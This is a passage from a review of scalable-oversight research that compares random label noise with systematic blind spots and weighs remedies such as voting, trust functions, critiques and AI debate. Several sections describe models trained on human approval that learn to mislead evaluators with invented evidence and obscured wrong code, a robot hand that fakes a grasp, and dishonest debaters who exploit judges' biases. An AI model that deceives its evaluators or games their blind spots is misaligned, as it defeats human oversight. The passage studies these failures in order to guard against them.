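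A standard correction for random label flips would not fix the length-dependent ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the flip rate. This assumes the same flip rate for every pair, so it treats a pair that nearly everyone gets wrong the same as one that nearly everyone gets right.

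Small consistent errors can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a preference rate that shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this creates a reward gap of only 0.12. But if the shift recurs across a class of prompts, it gives one style of answer a steady advantage.

Some consistent errors are harmless because they don't change which answer looks better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shifted labelers' ratings systematically along the scale, and reward models trained on the shifted ratings were about as accurate as before. Presumably the shift mostly changed how strong each preference looked, not its direction.

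Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, made a similar comparison with medical images. Their labeler was BiomedCLIP, an AI model trained on 15 million biomedical figures and their captions. They trained some small image classifiers on a few expert labels and thousands of BiomedCLIP's labels. They trained others on correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to match BiomedCLIP's error rate.

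They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with a condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When there were several conditions, they averaged the AUCs. The table shows results with 100 expert labels, and its last column gives the range of differences across every number of expert labels they tried.

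| Images | Error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue, with or without cancer | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 | −0.090 to −0.111 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 | −0.075 to −0.195 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 | +0.027 to +0.044 |

BiomedCLIP's errors were therefore worse than random ones by about 0.08 to 0.20 on the first two datasets, but slightly better on the third.

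The tissue images give the cleanest comparison because there was only one yes-or-no question. BiomedCLIP's own AUC was about 0.84, and classifiers trained on 50,000 of its labels ended up close to that, whether they also had ten expert labels or a thousand. With only ten expert labels, adding BiomedCLIP's labels raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.846. But a classifier trained on 5,000 expert labels alone reached 0.970. Adding 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered this to 0.954, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874, so in this case more data did teach the classifier BiomedCLIP's errors.

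The skin results are harder to interpret because BiomedCLIP classified lesions only as malignant or benign, and the researchers applied that classification to eight diagnoses. Its labels therefore lacked detail as well as being wrong, and the missing detail probably accounts for some of the gap.

Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal on chest X-rays to the rarity of each disease. Suppose a disease appears in 50 of 1,000 X-rays. Random flips at a rate of 28.3% leave about 36 of the 50 correctly marked, but they also mark about 269 of the other 950 as diseased, so only 12% of the positive labels are correct. BiomedCLIP only classified X-rays as normal or abnormal, and the researchers used that classification for all 15 labels. This crude method was still informative because an abnormal X-ray is more likely than a normal one to show almost any given disease. The exception was the "no finding"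 label, which abnormal X-rays are less likely to have. Classifiers trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC of 0.284 on that label, far worse than guessing.

This reversal is consistent with the flip formula. Random flips preserve the ranking of more and less likely cases, but for rare diseases they weaken the signal so much that 5,000 labels may be too few to detect it. With a much larger dataset, random errors might again do less harm than BiomedCLIP's errors.

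BiomedCLIP is also an extreme case, because a single model makes the same mistake on similar images. A pool of human labelers would make both shared and random errors, so the gap between their labels and randomly corrupted ones would probably be smaller.

### Can a student outgrow its supervisor?

Larger classifiers did not avoid BiomedCLIP's errors. Xu and colleagues tried six classifiers on the tissue images, the largest with 11 times as many parameters as the smallest. With 50 or fewer expert labels, their best AUCs all fell between 0.841 and 0.865.

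Language models had given a more hopeful result a few years earlier. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They studied an analogy in which a weak model supervises a stronger one:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
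3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it can do.

The result is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the well-trained large model that the student recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Recovering about half was typical when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. Encouraging the student to make confident predictions raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although the training rewarded them for matching the supervisor's labels.

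The likely reason is that the student had already learned a good deal about the task. Weak labels only had to indicate which of its abilities to use, and the answers it already tended to give often contradicted the supervisor's mistakes. Most of the medical classifiers had previously learned from ordinary photographs, so they had probably learned little about cancer that could counteract BiomedCLIP's errors.

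Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of human writing, so it may be able to predict what people will believe, including their misconceptions. It is less likely to have learned what mistakes GPT-2 makes. Students also recovered much less of the gap when trained to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, the setting closest to ordinary human feedback.

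Some participants in the forum dispute have cited these results as evidence that labelers' mistakes need not be disastrous. Others note that the outcome depends on whether a model, as it grows, improves faster at the task or at predicting its supervisor's errors. Results from weak model supervisors are only indirect evidence of which would happen with human supervisors.

What a model learns from its supervisor's errors depends on whether it can represent them, as well as on their size. For example, a model that scores typed essays using only their length and vocabulary will learn to overrate long essays if its supervisor does. But if the supervisor marked handwritten originals and overrated neat handwriting, the model can't copy that preference, because it never sees the handwriting.

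Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine its value to a student. In their example, supervisors in two worlds have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels, and the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger part.

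Random noise is nearly harmless because it has no pattern for the student to represent. Li and Cai's proofs cover only linear learners, for which training one student on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same result as training a student on each set and mixing the two students. Large language models do not generally learn this way, so the exact formulas may not apply to them. The theory also implies that a developer cannot in general tell from unlabeled data alone which supervisor a student should learn from.

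### How optimisation finds the judge's mistakes

In the examples so far, a judge's mistakes did not affect which outputs the judge saw. They do when a developer uses the judgements to choose outputs or train a model. *Optimisation pressure* is the tendency of training or selection to find whatever scores well, including outputs whose flaws the judge misses.

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs hide a flaw that makes the judge give them top marks, above any sound output. If the developer generates 16 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a flawed one is

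1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

With four outputs the chance is 19%, and with 64 it is 96%. More than half of the outputs the developer uses would be flawed, yet the judge would seem reliable on a random sample, where only one output in twenty would be a problem.

If the judge's errors are random instead, and it gives top marks to a random 5% of outputs, the developer will again keep one of these 56% of the time. But that output will be no more likely than any other to contain a flaw, and a second, independent judge would probably not give it top marks too. Training can increase the share of outputs that exploit a blind spot because the blind spot is predictable, but it cannot exploit random errors because nothing about an output predicts them.

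In an early case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people compare video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to grasp the ball.

### Models trained on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval could make a language model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they trained reward models either on people's judgements of similar answers or on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing just the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

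The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training the model made them approve more of its outputs, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
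|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the last column from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, so a few gullible people cannot explain the rise. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

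The results for stories suggest blind spots. After training, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers on average. Sampling error aside, at least 40% of the wrong answers must each have been more likely than not to be accepted, because a smaller share could not bring the average to 70.2% even if everyone accepted every answer in that share. A majority vote among enough evaluators would confirm the mistake in these answers. Before training, the average was 46.7%, which is possible without any such answers. The same is true of the average for programs even after training, so the program results do not establish blind spots.

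After training, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and they sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the full test set. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

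A follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes how realistic that reward was. They examined the original code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the story at all. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score mainly by making its answers more convincing.

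Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on stories with the general reward, but this time they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

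In a reply published with the forum version of the follow-up, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they never rewarded deception directly.

The follow-up makes the original result much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where developers would try to give the model the information it needs. But it does not rule out the effect. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong might have become more persuasive. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. And on tasks beyond a judge's capability limit, a reward that cannot distinguish right answers from convincing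 wrong ones may be realistic.

### Could AI safety research contain the same hidden errors?

Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when reviewers have to judge AI-written safety research. In the plan they examine, AI agents help research whether the next, more capable system is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability looks high enough, developers deploy the system, which then helps assess its successor.

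The argument holds even if no agent sabotages the work. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, training will concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the system under test that it is being tested. Some correct solutions may also rest on arguments that no reviewer can follow, in which case reviewers could not find errors in similar arguments.

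A safety assessment could be wrong even if every study in it is sound, because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each halve the odds that a system is dangerous, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one study, it falls only to 33%. Agents that share training data, or are copies of the same model, are likely to produce studies that share assumptions.

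In physics, later experiments exposed mistakes such as the belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on such corrections, because the experiment that exposes an over-optimistic assessment might be the release of a dangerous system.

A reader of the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong objected that people will give all AI-written research less weight, because they will know that some of it is bad but not which parts. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort rather than false confidence.

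This is a strong objection, but discounting each paper is not enough if the errors are shared. A reader who treated a hundred papers as independent, and reduced the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.1 for each, would reduce them by a factor of nearly 14,000 in total. The reader also has to limit the weight of the whole collection, which requires some idea of how strongly the papers' errors are connected.

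Others think that much of the work will be easier to check than the paper suggests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much empirical safety research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Another LessWrong reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, pointed out that engineers can measure whether their tests cover the situations that matter, instead of relying on one overall judgement. This would make some vague questions checkable, but the reader conceded that it would not solve the problem of connected evidence or show that a test measures the right thing.

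A third reader thought the paper understates the difficulty, because everyone may frame the problem in the same wrong way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated the risk of mortgage-backed investments using data from years when house prices had only risen. Their calculations could be correct given those data, and more analysts using the same data would have reached much the same answer.

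## Which remedies work against noise, and which against blind spots?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap labels or a few expert ones, and the better choice depends on how many blind spots the task contains. Suppose one expert, who is right 85% of the time on any item, costs as much as eleven ordinary labelers. A majority of the eleven is right about 92% of the time on items where each labeler is right 70% of the time, but only 8% of the time on blind spots, where each is right 30% of the time. The eleven labelers are therefore more accurate overall than the expert only if blind spots make up less than about 8.5% of the items.

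### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

The developer could also spend the money on labeling more items once each. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this with AI models in place of people. They trained the language model Llama-3 8B on questions with two possible answers, taken from standard language tests. Correct labels cost a notional $1 each, and weak labels from a much smaller model cost $0.10. The larger model learned from the weak labels first, then the correct ones. The table shows the best result at each budget. The last column is calculated from the prices.

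| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | About half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

At first, weak labels gave the most improvement for the money, because they were right often enough to move the model toward correct answers. After a while, more of them added little, and correct labels became worth their higher price. Larger models needed fewer labels of either kind. Putting two worked examples before each question also improved results by up to 5 percentage points at the same budget.

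In one variation, Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the items the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 but made no difference at larger budgets. It is also a poor way to find blind spots, because a model that has learned a shared mistake will probably be confident on the items that need an expert.

One reader of the study suggested repeating it with human labelers, in case weak human labels differ from weak model labels in important ways. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. If so, weak human labels might stop being useful at a smaller budget. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts. Their expensive labels were correct by definition, but the benchmark audits found many mistakes in experts'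 answers.

### Learning which labels to believe

Instead of paying for better labels, a developer can try to discard the bad ones. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this with labels from a weak model:

1. Have the weak model answer questions whose correct answers are already known.
2. Train a small network, the trust function, to predict whether each answer is right from the weak model's internal activity as it finishes the answer.
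3. Have the weak model label new questions, and use the trust function to score each label.
4. Train a stronger model on only the highest-scoring labels.

In one test with multiple-choice questions, the weak model scored 43.1%. The stronger model scored 73.8% before training and 74.7% after training on a random selection of weak labels. Training on trusted labels raised its score to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct answers. Across eight combinations of models, training on trusted labels did significantly better than training on correct answers once and significantly worse twice, with no clear difference in the other five.

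The gain was smaller in competition mathematics. With one pair of models, random weak labels gave 26.0%, trusted labels 26.6% and correct answers 27.4%. Only 69% of the trusted mathematics labels were right, compared with 98% for the multiple-choice questions.

Unlike repeated sampling, a trust function can catch mistakes that a weak model makes consistently, because it learns from correct answers rather than from agreement among the model's answers. But it needs correct answers to similar questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. If the "correct" answers contain misconceptions that people share, the function will learn to rate those as trustworthy too.

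Developers can try to estimate how well a human labeler can judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that accounts for how closely a labeler's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. Models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy. Developers cannot safely base these reliability estimates on agreement with the majority, which misleads the Dawid–Skene method when labelers share a blind spot.

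### What debate did for people who lacked information

Giving evaluators a reason to doubt their first impression might remove a blind spot, while adding another vote from the same pool does not. An AI critic can provide such a reason by pointing out a possible flaw, and so can an opponent in a debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018, assumed that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting it.

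Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about a science fiction story that the judge had not read. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which software had verified. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argued for one answer. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate gave no advantage (78%, compared with 80% for consultancy).

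A few months later, AI debaters did better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task and chose the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

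The main objection is that consultancy is too easy to beat, because in both studies the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede this point about their own experiments, which used the same baseline with AI judges. The figures from Michael and colleagues suggest how much it matters. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right 60% of the time with a dishonest consultant and about 88% of the time with an honest one. If those rates stayed the same for an adviser who was right 86% of the time, judges would score

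(0.86 × 88%) + (0.14 × 60%) = 84%

which is what they scored with debate. Most of debate's advantage in overall accuracy could therefore disappear with a fairly reliable adviser. But judges would still accept 40% of that adviser's wrong answers, and training on their approval could make those answers more common.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI consultant choose its own answer, and AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second AI argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. One of the researchers later acknowledged that overall accuracy was somewhat lower with the opponent than without. When judges had access to the same material as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over having them answer alone.

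The human judges in these studies mostly lacked information. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so the judge was close to guessing. Debate turned many of those guesses into correct answers by supplying evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The results are weaker evidence about judges who start with a firm, mistaken view. In 29% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

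UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* mentions earlier studies in which dishonest debaters also won by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. One of those studies proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. It lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which cannot change its definitions to fit what the opponent said later.

### Can debate correct people who start out wrong?

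In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people could hold mistaken beliefs. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to give wrong answers to several questions about their history. About half of the participants started with the wrong general belief. Each participant answered a question with two possible answers, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered the same question again.

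Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate result is encouraging, but the percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. The group also started below 50%, so a debate that merely unsettled people's beliefs would have raised its score. Combining this group with others who read a debate before discussing it gives better evidence. Of the combined group, 61.3% were right after reading.

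Debate also made voting more useful. Before the debate, a majority vote in small groups was right 43.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. Afterwards it was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. We would expect this if debate had raised item accuracy above one half on some questions. Accuracy did not improve when groups discussed the debate together (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). AI judges gained little from voting. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three beat its best member by only 0.06 percentage points, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

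Other recent experiments with people have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy on disputed factual claims, and human judges were 70.1% accurate with debate. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined 196 written verdicts on debates in which one side used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias. The judge sided with that debater in 121 of them (62%). Judges seemed to do better when they relied on physical evidence, though the samples were small.

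The assumption that lying is harder also looks doubtful when people are unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI arguing for a falsehood persuaded unsure people as often as one arguing for the truth. It was less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. No opponent challenged the AI in these conversations, so a good rebuttal might still have exposed the falsehood.

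### When one critique is enough

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve programming or logic problems and another say whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. The baseline was fairer than in the earlier studies because the first model argued for its own solution in both conditions and neither model had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

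The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. This is useful for training, which would otherwise reward those wrong solutions. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the two pairs where the critic did not help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic that shares the judge's blind spot misses the same errors, and a judge who defers to the critic adopts the critic's mistakes.

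### Asking the advisers to settle their differences

Debaters try to win, which can conflict with finding the truth. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two AI advisers with different answers to settle their disagreement together. At each turn, each adviser reads the other's arguments, identifies the *crux* (the premise or step on which they differ), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker AI judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

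The researchers used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a larger set covering 285 graduate-level subjects. They kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always copying the more accurate adviser | 64.6% |

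Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but debate was a weak baseline. A judge choosing at random between the two advisers' answers would have scored 50%. Copying the more accurate adviser would have beaten every method, although a developer would need to know which adviser that was. The result also varied by pair. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.5% by resolving their disagreements, well below the 64.4% Sonnet 4 scored alone. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 scored 67.6%, above Kimi K2's 64.9%.

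The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607. The judge almost never caught the error when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*. People might do little better, since they showed confirmation bias when researching an AI's answers. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

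The method has a more basic limit as a remedy for blind spots. It starts from a disagreement between the advisers, so it can't catch a case where both make the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues left such cases out of the experiment and assumed that the advisers were honest.

### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

In May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a form of debate that could tolerate blind spots without anyone knowing where they are. In the theory of debate, debaters break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach one that a person can answer. If people are consistently wrong about that question, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate to it.

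The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may change the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions, however he likes. The researchers claim that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of the questions.

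Suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can overwrite two human answers. Alice says that a program is safe and has three arguments, each sufficient on its own and each resting on a different human answer. Bob can defeat only two of them, so Alice wins. Now suppose that the program is unsafe, and that Alice's case works only because people are wrong about two of the questions. Bob overwrites both with the right answers, and Alice loses. However, Alice would also lose if she had only two sound arguments for a true statement.

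Bob could not write out his choice for every possible question, so the researchers suggest saving a copy of him at the start, as in cross-examination, and asking the copy whether to overwrite each answer as the question comes up. They would also test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it does not overwrite too many answers. This would be difficult in practice because the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

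A larger difficulty is choosing the set of questions on which to measure ε. If people are wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions, a dishonest debater could win on 10,000 of them, and training would reward debaters for finding those. People could then be wrong on nearly every question that comes up in a debate, even though their error rate on ordinary questions would still be 1%.

Setting Bob's limit by ordinary questions could also give him too much power. One commenter imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could overwrite them all. Alice would then lose even if she were right, unless she could prove her case without those answers. Setting the limit by the questions that come up in debates would avoid this problem. Developers could observe those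 questions, but would have no obvious reason to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known true answer. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI offered two partial solutions. For some questions, a team with more time and expertise can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers would give some idea of ε. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

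The first option would reveal slips, and errors caused by a lack of time or training, but not misconceptions that the expert team shares. The second option finds the most protection that developers can afford, which may be less than they need, and it does not measure human error.

### Which remedy fits which failure?

| Remedy | What it can fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More votes on each item | Noise | Proven for independent labelers who are right more often than not; makes blind spots worse |
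| Many weak labels, then some correct ones | Noise, and some consistent errors once correct labels arrive | Mallen and Belrose, using labels from models |
| Trust functions | A weak model's errors, random or consistent | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, where correct answers to similar questions exist |
| A single critique | Errors that the critic can see and the judge can check | Elasky and colleagues, in three of five pairs of AI models |
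| Debate | Missing information, and possibly mistaken beliefs | Good for hidden texts with verified quotations; modest for mistaken beliefs, from Carro and colleagues |
| Disagreement resolution | Errors that only one adviser makes | Jiang and colleagues, with AI judges; on average no better than copying the stronger adviser |
| Letting a debater overwrite answers | Blind spots in unknown places | A theoretical argument, not yet an experiment |

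None of these remedies fixes an ill-posed item, which needs a clearer question. The evidence is much stronger for remedies against noise than for those against blind spots, partly because noise is easier to study. A researcher can introduce random errors and know that they are errors, but a blind spot shared by all experts would also affect the answer key.

The order of the remedies probably matters. Voting makes blind spots worse, so it makes sense to give labelers a critique or a debate before counting their votes. The voting results from Carro and colleagues support this order, but only for short debates on ten topics. UK AISI still lists confidence weighting, pooling, discussion and extra time for reflection as open questions for judging AI systems that know more than their judges.
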